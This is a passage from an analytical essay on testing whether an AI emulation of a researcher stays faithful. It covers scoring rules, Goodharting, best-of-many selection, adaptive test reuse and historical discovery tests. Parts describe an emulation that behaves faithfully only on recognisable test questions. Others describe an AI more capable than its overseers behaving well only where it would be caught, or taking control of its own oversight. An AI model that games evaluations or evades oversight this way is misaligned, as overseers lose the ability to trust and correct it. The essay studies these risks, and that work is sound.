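Brandt may not have many surprising papers. Suppose that 3 of her 12 later papers qualify and that the pass rates of 30 and 5 per cent apply to each paper separately. A faithful emulation would then fail on all three about 34 per cent of the time, and a copier about 86 per cent. Three failures would lower the testers' belief that the emulation is faithful from 20 per cent to about 9 per cent, which is far from ruling it out. The shortage may be worse for the senior researchers whom people would most like to emulate. The *Science* article that Larrègue and Gingras criticise (by a different Cui from the one behind *InquiTree*) found that highly disruptive papers became rarer over the careers of 64,385 scientists who had each worked for at least 40 years. If Larrègue and Gingras are right about the index, though, the decline may only reflect changing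 citation habits.

Choosing the targets after the fact causes a different problem, known in weather and economic forecasting as the forecaster's dilemma. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that if evaluators look only at cases where something extreme happened, forecasters do best by exaggerating the chance of extremes. An emulation that always predicted Brandt would abandon her usual approach would be right about the change on all three surprising papers. It would be wrong on the other nine, but the testers would never see those errors.

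Outside events can make a faithful emulation mispredict any paper, but they may affect surprising papers more often. Brandt may have changed direction because she met a statistician at a conference or because a company released a dataset. If most of her surprising papers began that way, faithful emulations might pass 6 per cent of the time rather than 30, while copiers still passed 5 per cent. A pass would then raise the testers' belief that the emulation is faithful only from 20 to about 23 per cent, no more than the easy test did.

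### Better questions for hard targets

The testers can remove many outside causes by including them in the question. For example, they can tell the emulation that Brandt has started working with a certain statistician, give it the statistician's papers or a description of the new dataset, state the problem, and ask how Brandt would approach it. Ajith and colleagues did something similar in their forecasting tasks when they supplied a future paper's team or its key references. The copier and the underlying model without Brandt's papers should receive the same information, since the statistician's methods may reveal the answer. Someone who hasn't read the target paper should write the problem statement, if possible from material that existed before Brandt began the project.

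A forced choice makes the answers easier to score. For each target, the testers describe four approaches in the same style and at the same length:

- the approach Brandt took
- the approach she had usually taken before
- two approaches that other competent researchers took to the same problem

The second option catches models that copy, and the last two catch models that know what good research looks like but not what Brandt would do. The alternatives have to be plausible, because a fairly simple model can do very well when the alternative is random, as the 95 per cent accuracy in Shi and Evans shows. Forced choice tests only recognition, though, and users with an unsolved problem won't have a list that contains the right answer.

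The emulation should also assign a probability to each option, because counting only its first choice throws away information. Suppose that on the three surprising papers it gives Brandt's real approach 35, 30 and 20 per cent, and always puts more on her usual one. The copier gives the real approach 5, 10 and 10 per cent. Both score zero out of three on first choices. But multiplying the probabilities gives 0.021 for the emulation and 0.0005 for the copier, so the emulation's forecasts made these three outcomes 42 times as probable. (The logarithm of such a product is a standard score for forecasts, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probabilities.)

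To avoid the forecaster's dilemma, the testers should score all 12 papers in this way without telling the emulation which ones are surprising. Suppose that on the nine ordinary papers, where Brandt did use her usual approach, the copier gives that approach a probability of 90 per cent and the emulation gives it only 45. The emulation loses a factor of two on each of these papers, or 512 across the nine, and the copier scores about 12 times better over all 12 papers. To beat the copier, the emulation has to predict a change on the problems where Brandt changed her approach, but not on the others. If the testers want hard cases to count for more, *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) describes ways to give extreme outcomes more weight while still rewarding honest forecasts.

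An emulation that beats both the copier and the underlying model on such a test has probably learned something about when Brandt changes course. But three changes are too few to show whether it has learned how she thinks in general or only what makes her give up on a detector. Her publications also leave out most of the changes that failed. Shi and Evans note the same gap in their data, which include only papers that passed peer review. If Brandt tried four new approaches and published one, an emulation could predict the published one and still be wrong about when she would abandon the other three. Such errors would matter in a long project on an unfamiliar problem, where many of her first ideas would probably fail.

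## What happens when emulations are trained or selected to pass the test?

The tests described so far work best if nobody has built the emulation with the test in mind. If a laboratory used next-paper scores to decide which emulation of Paula Brandt to run, developers would train for the score and keep the highest-scoring version. Some of the changes that raised the score would make the emulation more like Brandt, but others would raise it without improving the likeness. This second kind of change is called Goodharting, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. It can happen without anyone cheating, because developers keep what scores well and fidelity is not the only thing that raises the score.

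### Predictions that are too broad to miss

The prediction "Brandt will make her deception detectors more reliable" would fit most of the papers she has written and probably most she will write. A judge who compares it with a later paper on detectors would find it hard to reject. Developers who select for matches may therefore end up with an emulation that makes predictions this broad, even if they don't intend to.

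A benchmark from September 2026 shows how hard it is to tell breadth from foresight. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduced IdeaForecastBench, which covers 52 machine-learning topics at 12 monthly cutoffs, or 624 cases. (This is a different Li from the one who wrote *Innovation by Displacement*.) In each case, a model reads earlier papers on the topic and proposes five research ideas. For each idea, a search program finds the ten most similar papers from the following four months. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, then rates each paper from 0 to 3 on three criteria: whether it addresses the same problem, whether it uses the same method, and how far it carries out the specific idea. A paper counts as a match if it scores at least 5 for problem and method combined and at least 2 for the specific idea.

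The models did best when they first summarised the recent literature and worked from the summary. With this strategy, Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, had at least one match among its five ideas in 95.4 per cent of cases. The figure was 75.6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 53.2 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B, a newer-generation Qwen model.

Li and colleagues then had GPT-4.1-mini rate a sample of the ideas for breadth, without showing it the later papers or telling it which model wrote each idea. On a scale from 0 to 12, Qwen2.5-14B's ideas averaged 6.48 and GPT-4.1's averaged 3.58. Across the whole sample, the narrowest ideas had a match 20.5 per cent of the time and the broadest 40.6 per cent.

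Li and colleagues caution that their results do not show that Qwen2.5-14B won by being vague. The correlation between breadth and matching was only 0.17, and it may partly reflect differences between models, strategies and topics. When they required the top rating for the specific idea, Qwen2.5-14B's lead shrank only from 19.8 to 18.1 percentage points. This doesn't rule out vagueness, because a paper can carry out a broad idea completely. Testing that explanation would require writing the same ideas in broader and narrower versions and scoring both.

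Human judges might not do much better. In an earlier version of the project, eight people judged whether ideas matched papers, and their agreement was little better than chance (Fleiss' kappa of 0.135). If people can barely agree on what a match is, a vague prediction could easily be counted as one.

Brandt's testers can respond by giving more credit to more specific predictions. They could compare each prediction with the target paper and with 100 papers by other researchers in her field. A prediction that matches the target scores log₂(100/*n*) bits, where *n* is the number of other papers it matches, and one that misses the target scores zero. A matching prediction scores 1 bit if it also fits 50 of the other papers, and 5.6 bits if it fits only 2. Making a prediction broader therefore raises its chance of matching the target but lowers its score if it does.

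Scoring predictions for specificity does not help against persistence, which means predicting that a researcher will continue earlier work. An emulation can describe Brandt's usual detector in great detail, and this very specific prediction will often be right. The testers should therefore score the persistence baseline for specificity too.

### Training on what later papers turned out to contain

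Developers can also directly reward a model for predictions that resemble later papers. Two projects from 2026 did this for research in general.

In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected about 17,000 papers. For each paper, a language model identified two "parent" papers whose ideas the paper combined, and wrote a short statement of the resulting insight. The task is to produce that insight from summaries of the two parents. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 10,335 papers about language processing. The model wrote eight candidate insights for each pair of parents, and a judge model scored each candidate from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real insight. Training then made the higher-scoring candidates more likely.

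On papers from after July 2023, the trained model, GIANTS-4B, averaged 5.97. The original model averaged 4.75, a copy trained to reproduce the real insights 5.01, and Google's much larger Gemini 3 Pro 4.43. He-Yueya and colleagues guarded against the obvious kinds of Goodharting. They used one judge for training and another for testing, so that exploiting the first judge's quirks alone would not raise the test score. They also reported results for papers whose parents were not in the training data, where the score rose from 4.87 to 6.11. Two PhD students compared 30 pairs of answers and, leaving out ties, found the trained model's answer closer to the real insight 90 per cent of the time. The comparison was tiny, but together with the other checks it suggests that the model really got better at predicting what papers would contain.

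Its score is still modest. Under the judge's instructions, a 5 or 6 means the answer partly overlaps with the real insight but misses at least one core mechanism or gets the assumptions wrong. The model also received the two parents, so it didn't have to decide what to build on.

In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write whole research proposals. Given a research question and up to five earlier papers, the models wrote a hypothesis, a method and a plan for experiments. To score a proposal, a program retrieved the ten most similar papers from the following year, and a judge model rated the proposal's similarity to each. The highest rating was the score. For training data, the researchers had a language model turn each of 2,823 conference papers from 2024 into the proposal that might have preceded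 it, then added written-out reasoning. Training raised Qwen2.5-14B's score from 63.0 to 69.7 on questions from 819 papers from 2025.

Three graduate students compared the trained model's proposals with proposals derived from real papers and judged them about equally good, with 25 wins, 25 losses and 10 ties. The students also preferred the trained model's proposals to the untrained model's. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent carry out two of the proposals, and one improved accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by about 4 per cent. So training a model towards later literature does not have to make its proposals worse.

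Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their score rewards mainstream and incremental work, because that is most of what conferences publish. The score does not directly measure novelty or correctness, and an original proposal that nobody pursues gets a low score. Two systems built to come up with research ideas scored 55.3 and 60.8, while the same model scored 63.0 when simply asked for a proposal. A developer who chose systems by this score would discard those two, even though Wang and colleagues conclude only that they were not built to forecast, not that their ideas are worse.

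Neither project measured how closely a model matched a particular person. GIANTS-4B trained only on papers about language, but it improved in every field that He-Yueya and colleagues tested, for example from 4.74 to 6.21 in robotics. This breadth is good evidence that it learned something general about how papers combine earlier ideas. It also means the gain can't be knowledge of any particular author.

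This could easily mislead Brandt's testers. Suppose that such training raises a model's score on her 12 targets from 7 to 9 without using any of her papers. If the developers train Brandt's emulation this way but compare it with a model that lacks this training, the general improvement will look like fidelity to Brandt. The comparison is fair only if the baseline has had all the same training except on her papers. Gu and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained one model on many researchers at once. Word overlap with the real papers rose, but most scores for consistency with the individual researcher fell.

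As a further safeguard, the developers can work out their method on one group of researchers, then test it on emulations of a second group, including Brandt, whose later papers have played no part in any decision. There are many candidates, since the dataset that Ajith and colleagues built links its papers to about 183,000 authors and their publication histories. If the score drops sharply for the second group, the method had adapted to the first. But a generic forecaster would also score about as well on both groups, so the testers still need the comparison with other researchers in the same field.

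### Keeping the best of many versions

Even developers who never train on a target can adapt to the test by trying many versions and keeping the best scorer. Suppose they build 40 emulations of Brandt, with different prompts and training settings, and each would match half of all possible targets. On a test of 12 targets, each should match about 6. If their results are independent, the best of the 40 will match about 9.6 on average.

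The chance that a single version matches 8 or fewer is 0.927, so the chance that all 40 do is 0.927⁴⁰, or about 5 per cent. The developers therefore have about a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one version that matches 9 or more. In the example at the start, 9 out of 12 looked better than the persistence baseline's 7. Here an emulation that is worse than that baseline gets the same score, and it would match only about 6 of 12 fresh targets.

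Testers can correct for this if they know how many versions there were. With a single version, a pass mark of 10 out of 12 keeps the chance of passing such an emulation below 5 per cent. With the best of 40 versions, they would have to require all 12, which hardly any faithful emulation would achieve.

People judging an emulation often won't know how many versions were tested before it was chosen. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks language models by having users vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that a few companies could test many versions there in private and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested as many as 27 private versions in a single month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also had models on the leaderboard. The paper recommends publishing every score, with no option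 to withdraw one, and limiting how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three.

Developers do more damage when they use each score to decide what to try next, a practice called adaptive reuse of the test. Suppose Brandt's testers ask one four-option question about each of the 12 targets and report only the total score. The developers submit one set of answers, then change a single answer and resubmit. If the total rises, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was. If it stays the same, both are wrong, and one more submission shows which of the other two options is correct. By repeating this for each question, they can score 12 out of 12 after at most 25 submissions without learning anything about how Brandt thinks.

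Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that a routine procedure can have a similar effect. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 test cases, each with 10,000 random measurements and a label chosen by coin toss, so no predictor could be expected to label new cases correctly more than half the time. Their imaginary analyst kept measurements that seemed related to the label in both sets of cases, then combined 500 of them into a predictor. It scored over 63 per cent on the test cases, and the analyst could discover that it was no better than chance only by trying it on fresh data.

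Dwork and colleagues also proposed a remedy called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the test data. If a predictor does about as well on the test data as on the training data, the analyst learns only that the two agree. Otherwise Thresholdout returns the test score with random noise added. The analyst can then ask many questions without learning much about particular test cases. But Brandt has only 12 test cases, and Thresholdout requires at least several hundred to keep the error within 10 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence.

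In practice, reusing a test has often done much less harm than these examples suggest. Researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same test images for almost a decade when Recht and colleagues collected new ones. Accuracy fell on the new images, but probably not because the classifiers had adapted to the old ones. If it had, the newest classifiers, which had the most opportunity to adapt, should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost the least. Each percentage point gained on the old ImageNet images went with a gain of 1.1 points on the new ones, and 1.7 points for CIFAR-10, a collection of smaller images. Recht and colleagues think the new images were a little harder, since they could recover the old accuracy almost exactly by picking the easiest ones. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) cites a similar replication for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, which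 found no overfitting.

This is somewhat reassuring for supporters of the next-paper test, but the test lacks most of what protected the image benchmarks. The biggest difference is that it has far fewer targets. If 40 independent versions of an emulation are each right half the time, the best of them scores about 80 per cent on 12 targets, 60 per cent on 120 and 53 per cent on 1,200. On the 50,000 images of the usual ImageNet test, it scores 50.5 per cent, so picking the best version gains almost nothing.

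*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that a test is harder to overfit when each case has many possible labels. By that argument, a forced choice among four approaches would be easier to overfit than ImageNet, which has a thousand labels.

Similarity between models is the one protection that probably carries over. Forty versions built on the same language model will make many of the same predictions, so they amount to fewer than 40 independent attempts. Picking the best of them will therefore gain less than the calculation above suggests, and would gain nothing if all 40 gave identical answers.

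For a test as small as Brandt's, the safest remedy is to stop counting a paper as evidence once it has influenced any choice, even the wording of a prompt. The developers can still use that paper for development, but fewer papers remain for the final test. If they use 6 of the 12 papers for development and keep the other 6 for a single final test, even a perfect score is compatible with a true match rate of 54 per cent. They would do better to make all their choices using other researchers' papers and test on Brandt's 12 papers only once.

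### Faithful only where somebody can check

An emulation could also match Brandt on material it recognises as her past work and behave differently on everything else, without any intention to deceive. Training rewards it only on problems Brandt has already answered, so a system that has learned to answer as Brandt did on questions like those gets the same reward as one that has learned to approach every problem as she would. On other questions, the first system might fall back on what the underlying language model would have said, or on whatever else its training happened to reward.

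Sealed forecasts are the most thorough remedy for the problems with past material. The developers deposit the emulation's predictions with somebody independent before Brandt has written the papers, and nobody opens them until the papers are out. Li and colleagues recommend freezing forecasts like this for their own benchmark. A paper that doesn't exist yet can't be in the training data, so sealing the forecasts prevents the leakage that would invalidate any next-paper test.

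When the testers seal the predictions, they should also fix the judge, the rules for a match and the pass mark. Otherwise they may interpret a near miss generously once they have seen the paper. They should also register every version that makes a forecast, since developers could otherwise seal 40 sets of predictions and open only the best. Brandt must not see the predictions either. If she reads one, likes it and writes the paper, the emulation will have been right because it influenced her. It would be difficult to keep its predictions from her if she used the emulation in her daily work.

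Sealing is slow because Brandt, at her recent rate, would need nearly two years to publish another 12 papers. By then the developers would probably have moved the emulation to a newer language model, so the sealed result would apply to a system that nobody runs any more.

Combining these remedies would deal reasonably well with most of the Goodharting described above. Specificity scoring removes the reward for vagueness. Testing on unseen researchers, against a baseline with the same training, separates fidelity from general forecasting skill. Retired targets and sealed forecasts leave developers nothing to select on. None of these remedies removes behaviour specific to the test, because each only improves the measurement of how well the emulation matches Brandt on problems she goes on to publish about. Her next paper is new to the emulation, but the question is still recognisably about Brandt's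 work, in her field, and of a size that fits into a paper.

The arithmetic used earlier for trajectory copiers also applies here. If an emulation that is faithful everywhere passes 85 per cent of the time, so does one that is faithful only on recognisable test questions. The likelihood ratio is 1, so no number of passes is evidence for one over the other.

Selection could even favour a system that has adapted to the test over a faithful emulation. A faithful emulation will get some predictions wrong, as Brandt herself would have, while a system that has adapted to the test can be more accurate than she would have been. If an emulation predicts Brandt's papers much better than she could have, the testers should suspect that its score partly reflects something other than fidelity.

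It is unclear how likely such a split is. Supporters can argue that the simplest way to predict all of Brandt's papers is to reason as she does, and that a system which has learned to do so should continue when the subject changes. Critics can reply that developers who search hard for a high score are not searching for the simplest system. Neither GIANTS nor the work on research proposals could resolve this disagreement, because both scored models only on questions that a later paper had answered.

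The testers are more likely to notice the split if they hide test questions among ordinary requests, without dates, titles or any mention of Brandt's publications. This would expose an emulation that recognises tests by their format, but not one that responds to the subject matter, because the testers can only hide questions that Brandt will eventually answer herself.

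## Can any historical test cover a problem that is new in kind?

Even sealed forecasts cover only problems that Paula Brandt later publishes on. Supporters hope to use her emulation on problems that differ from all past ones in what makes them hard, and her record can't include any of those. The history of science may offer a substitute, because some problems were new in kind when scientists solved them. Testers could give a model only the information those scientists had and see whether it finds what they found.

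### Asking a model for general relativity

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested the best-known test of this sort. According to Levine, Duvenaud and Radford's *Introducing talkie* (2026), he asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could independently discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. General relativity explains gravity as the curvature of space and time.

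General relativity is a hard theory to predict because so little evidence pointed to it. Zahavy (2026) notes in *LLMs can't jump* that Newton's law of gravity matched the observations of the time extremely well. Experiments had shown, to about one part in a billion, that a body's inertia and weight depend on the same mass. The only known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system that learned by correcting its errors would have had almost none to learn from.

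Zahavy, who also works at Google DeepMind, divides Einstein's work into a jump from experience to new axioms and a long deduction from those axioms. He thinks a modern language model could plausibly have derived the theory if given Einstein's physical assumptions. But he argues that language models are structurally incapable of making the jump, because neither patterns in data nor logical deduction will produce the axioms. His position paper is built around a single historical case, so it explains why models might fail the test but doesn't show that they do.

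Zahavy's distinction also implies that the 1911 cutoff is too late, because testing the most important jump would require a cutoff before 1907. In 1907 Einstein published the idea that acceleration mimics gravity, and by 1911 he had argued in print that gravity bends light. The training data for a model with a 1911 cutoff could therefore already include the jump. The model would still have to find the right equations, but Zahavy thinks models could plausibly do that.

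Models have had more success where data were plentiful. WAM's *NYU Abu Dhabi study shows AI can rediscover fundamental physics laws* (2026) describes an experiment in which fairly simple AI techniques were given measurements of dozens of particles from the 1950s and 1960s and recovered patterns that had taken physicists decades to identify. This is evidence that a machine can find a pattern without the mathematical tools that people used to find it. But the researchers already knew that these data contained a pattern worth finding, and Einstein had no comparable data.

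### What the historical models have done

Several teams have trained language models only on old text. Levine and colleagues trained a model with 13 billion parameters on English text from before 1931. General relativity was already 15 years old by then, so they suggest testing the model on later discoveries, such as Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and a 1942 patent for photocopying.

The reported results come from easier tests. One measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after the 1930 cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Another test gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few examples of Python and asked for new programs. The correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to an example. In the best case, a model was given a function that encoded a message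 by shifting each letter forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This suggests that it understood something about inverse operations, but inventing a theory is much harder.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, came closer to Hassabis's date by training a model with 7.24 billion parameters on English text from 1700 to 1913. They checked that it assigned lower probability to descriptions of events after 1913 than to descriptions of earlier ones. The model scored 27.9 per cent on a set of difficult school science questions, where guessing would score about 25. A small modern model, Qwen3-4B, scored 51.6 per cent. If the 1913 model failed to discover general relativity, we would learn little about what language models can do, because it can barely answer the school questions. Its training text is also poorly suited to the task,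 since Royal Society papers make up only 0.13 per cent of it and much of the physics and geometry that Einstein used was in German, French or Italian.

Michael Hla's GPT-1900 project is more directly about discovery. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version of the model that received evidence 19th-century physics could not explain, such as radioactive decay and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Training rewarded the model for reasoning about why the old physics failed, and it scored 0.58 on a physics evaluation. However, someone who knew the later physics had selected the relevant observations. Zahavy also points out that noticing a contradiction is different from finding the axioms that resolve it.

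Leaked information could undermine all of these experiments. Levine and colleagues filtered their training text, but their model still contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Such facts can get in through a wrong date in a catalogue or a modern introduction to an old book. Another description from Hla's project, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, says the standard GPT-1900 base model includes some data from after 1900, which is why the project also trained a stricter version. A few sentences about curved space could spoil the relativity test, and they would be much harder to notice than a reference to the United Nations.

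### Why discovering relativity is not imitating Einstein

A relativity test would measure competence, because a model could pass without reasoning as Einstein did. The mathematician David Hilbert was racing Einstein to the equations of general relativity in 1915, and a model that worked like Hilbert would do just as well on the test.

A test of fidelity to Einstein and a test of discovery would sometimes reward opposite answers. By 1913 Einstein and his friend Marcel Grossmann had almost reached the correct equations. As Zahavy recounts, they gave them up because Grossmann wrongly concluded that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak and unchanging. Einstein published a different and much messier set, and took two more years to return to the right approach. An emulation of Einstein as he was in 1912 should therefore predict the wrong equations for 1913, and that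 prediction would fail a discovery test.

Fidelity to a researcher may still help an emulation make discoveries. Commenting on Zahavy's argument, the newsletter The Ruffian suggests that convictions unsupported by the data often guide great scientists in their search. Faraday's Christian belief in an orderly creation led him to expect a unity underlying apparently separate forces, and Einstein was convinced that the universe is a unified whole. If Brandt has such convictions, they might show up in her papers and letters, and an emulation might apply them to a problem unlike any she has worked on.

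But the same conviction can help with one problem and mislead on another. After general relativity, Einstein spent much of the last 30 years of his life looking for a theory that would unify gravity with electromagnetism, and never found one. A faithful emulation of him would also have pursued that unsuccessful search.

Testers could combine the two kinds of test by training a model on old text, training it further on one scientist's papers and letters, and scoring it against what that scientist did next, mistakes included. Doing this for many scientists who faced something radically new would show whether a method of building emulations can stay faithful through such a change. Whether the results would tell testers anything about Brandt and a problem that nobody has faced is partly a general question about induction.

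### Three arguments about induction

The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that any record of the past fits more than one rule for continuing it. He called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the second claim implies that the emeralds nobody has examined by then are blue.

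Grue is an artificial property, but sensible rules can also agree on every case seen so far and differ on the next. If you put points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, the lines divide the circle into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one, two, three, four and five points. Six points give at most 31 regions, although most people would expect 32.

Testing an emulation on Brandt's 12 later papers likewise can't show whether it is always faithful or faithful only where people can check its answers. Goodman's solution was to prefer terms that people have long used successfully in predictions, which is why they expect emeralds to be green. This works reasonably well for emeralds, but nobody has a long record of predicting how emulations behave on new kinds of problem.

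John Norton, a philosopher of science, argues that whether an induction is good depends on facts about its subject, not on a general rule. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, a chemist can conclude that all bismuth does, because samples of a pure element generally share a melting point. An inference of the same form from a few samples of wax that melt at 91°C is not justified, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. Testing more samples of one wax would not help the chemist predict the melting points of the others.

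On this view, the testers need a fact that connects Brandt's past papers to the new problem. One candidate is that researchers keep the same style of thinking whatever they work on. If that were well established and the emulation had learned the style itself, even a small test could support a broad conclusion. But the evidence for a stable style would come from problems that people have already faced, and a problem new in kind might make Brandt think differently. The bound on error in distant cases is limited in the same way, because one of its terms depends on what Brandt would do on the new problems.

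Scientists often accept a theory because it beats all the rivals they can think of. Kyle Stanford, another philosopher of science, argues that they have repeatedly overlooked alternatives that fitted the evidence equally well and that later scientists accepted. For example, astronomers could explain Mercury's orbit by an unseen planet, an error in their observations, or perhaps a small correction to Newton's law, but none of them had thought of curved spacetime.

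Brandt's testers rule out rival explanations too, including persistence, drift in her field and the general ability of the underlying model. If the emulation beats these baselines, the best remaining explanation may be that it thinks as she does, but the true explanation could be one the testers haven't considered. This seems to have happened often enough in the history of science to take seriously, though we can't tell from that history how likely it is in this case.

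These arguments apply to all reasoning from experience, including the belief that bread will still be nourishing tomorrow. They show that the testers need some reason beyond a high score to think that the new problem resembles the old ones in the ways that matter, but they don't show that past tests are worthless.

### What could make an alignment problem new in kind

People who think that some alignment problems are new in kind usually point to three features.

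One is that the system may be more capable than the people overseeing it. People already rely on experts who know more than they do, such as surgeons, but surgeons are about as intelligent as their patients, and other surgeons can review their work. An AI system that understood its overseers' methods better than they did could behave well whenever those methods would catch it misbehaving. Brandt's detectors have only had to work on systems that weren't clearly better than she was at understanding detectors.

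The answers may also be impossible to check. No benchmark can confirm that a plan for overseeing a much more capable system will work. People can judge how convincing the plan is, but a convincing plan can still be wrong.

Finally, the decision may be impossible to repeat. If a company deploys a system that then takes control of its own oversight, the company can't try a different plan. Scientists have mostly been able to try again. The eclipse observations of 1919 supported Einstein's prediction that the Sun bends starlight, and astronomers then repeated the measurement many times with better instruments.

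Each of these features has some precedent on its own. For example, before scientists on the Manhattan Project tested the first atomic bomb, they calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They had to be right the first time, but they were working with nuclear reactions, which they understood fairly well and which could not deceive them. The claim that an alignment problem is new in kind is strongest when the problem has all three features.

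The features limit some tests more than others. A discovery test needs a known right answer, so it can't include a problem whose answer nobody can check. A fidelity test needs only a record of what the researcher did. If Brandt wrote a paper on overseeing a system more capable than herself, the testers could use it as a target without knowing whether her plan would work. But she would already have faced that problem, so they could read her paper instead of asking the emulation.

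### Replies to the objection

Supporters can reply that many past problems were new in kind at the time. Einstein, for example, was the first to explain gravity as the geometry of spacetime instead of as a force. If emulations of many different scientists stayed faithful through changes like this, it would be odd to insist that they must fail at the next one.

This is a good reply to anyone who says that historical tests can't cover radical novelty at all. If emulations passed on 20 out of 20 such episodes, and the episodes were a random sample, the testers could be 95 per cent confident of a pass rate above 86 per cent on other episodes of the same sort. But that figure would apply to a new alignment problem only if it were also of that sort, and it might differ in two ways that successes in physics and biology wouldn't test. Historians choose their episodes from problems that somebody eventually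 solved and that other people could recognise as solved, and the new problem may not meet either condition. Nature also did not adapt to what the physicists were doing, whereas an AI system might adapt to its overseers.

A second reply is that hard problems break into familiar parts. Overseeing a more capable system might require a detector, limits on what the system can do, and a procedure for deciding when to shut it down. Brandt has worked on detectors for years, and other people have worked on the rest. If each part resembles earlier work, the testers can check the emulation on each one.

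Some problems probably do break up this way, and an emulation would then be useful even if the whole problem had no precedent. But someone has to decide what the parts are. Einstein and Grossmann had most of the right parts of general relativity in 1913, and one wrong assumption about how they fitted together delayed the theory by two years. If the difficulty lies in how a more capable system would exploit the gaps between a detector and a shutdown procedure, an emulation could score well on detectors and on shutdown procedures and still miss it.

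The third reply is that the objection would also rule out trusting Brandt herself. She has never overseen a system more capable than she is, so if no past record can justify trust in her emulation, none can justify trust in her. Yet somebody has to work on the problem, and most people would rather have a researcher with a good record than one without.

The reply is right about competence. Anyone who would rely on Brandt must infer from her past work how she would do on an unfamiliar problem, and critics can't demand a guarantee from the emulation that they would not demand from her. But users of the emulation must also infer that it still matches Brandt on that problem. Suppose she has a 40 per cent chance of solving it, and the emulation has a 50 per cent chance of staying faithful to her. If an unfaithful emulation has a 10 per cent chance of solving the problem, the emulation's overall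 chance is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 25 per cent. Brandt can also learn as she works on the problem, which her emulation may not be able to do.

### Claimed limits on what models can discover

Some critics go further and claim that language models can't make any discoveries beyond their training data. If they are right, an emulation built on one would fail wherever Brandt herself had to find something really new. Two papers from 2026 set out formal limits but reach very different conclusions.

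Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, define a boundary beyond which a language model can't perform a task reliably. A task lies beyond it if at least one of three conditions holds:

- the answer falls outside the convex hull of the training data
- the task requires causal reasoning that the model's learned correlations do not contain
- the task concerns something that first became available after the training data ended, and past patterns don't continue to hold

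The first condition is far too broad. Balestriero and colleagues found that almost every new point in a high-dimensional space lies outside the hull, including images that models classify correctly. Kimuya and colleagues defend the condition by saying that a language model only interpolates statistically and cannot extrapolate, but this assumes what the argument was supposed to establish.

Their experiment is good evidence for a narrower conclusion, that a model's invented measurements should not be accepted. They asked a language model to write programs that generate data for an unusual electrical circuit, with and without a full description of the procedure, and compared the results with real measurements. The generated data fitted Ohm's law almost perfectly, with a typical deviation of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, against about 0.006 ohms in the real experiment. Real sensors are noisy, so the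 near-perfect fit showed that the data was fake. With the full description, the generated voltages also stayed in the wrong range. But a physicist who made up readings without running the experiment might also get the noise wrong, and the result is little evidence about whether a model can find a new theory or proof.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, argue more carefully and do not conclude that models can't make discoveries. They start from a method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 per cent. Similarly, the share of training facts that appear exactly once estimates the total probability of the unseen facts.

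Earlier work had used this share to show that a well-calibrated model must sometimes state falsehoods. That work assumed that every unseen statement was equally likely to be true, which left almost no room for discoveries. Uzunoglu and colleagues replace this assumption with a "frontier" of plausible but unproven statements, each with a probability of being true between α and β. They then prove, roughly, that

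probability of stating a discovery ≤ β × (share of facts seen once + calibration error + sampling error)

If the share is 0.2, β is 0.5 and the two errors are negligible, at most 10 per cent of the model's statements will be discoveries. At the frontier, such a model would produce at least one falsehood for every discovery.

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the idea by training two open models on a database from November 2024 to propose chemical formulas for new materials. They then checked the proposals against materials added by September 2025. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. The models found more of the new materials as this share rose, and the same pattern appeared when the models predicted changes to DNA sequences. The effect did not depend simply on how varied the training data were. It disappeared when the models went over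 the same examples three or five times.

They found that training on DNA sequences improved the search for materials only when the model also trained on materials. Without materials data, it made far fewer discoveries, and rare examples no longer helped. If emulations behave the same way, a rich record of Brandt's work on detectors may be of little use on a problem that is new in kind, where nobody has any data. But these were fairly small models doing two narrow tasks, so the result may not extend to research in general.

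The bound limits how often a single statement will be a discovery, but in practice a system can produce many statements and check them. If only one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, a system that makes 50,000 independent attempts and can reliably recognise a success has a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one.

### Evidence from the Riemann hypothesis

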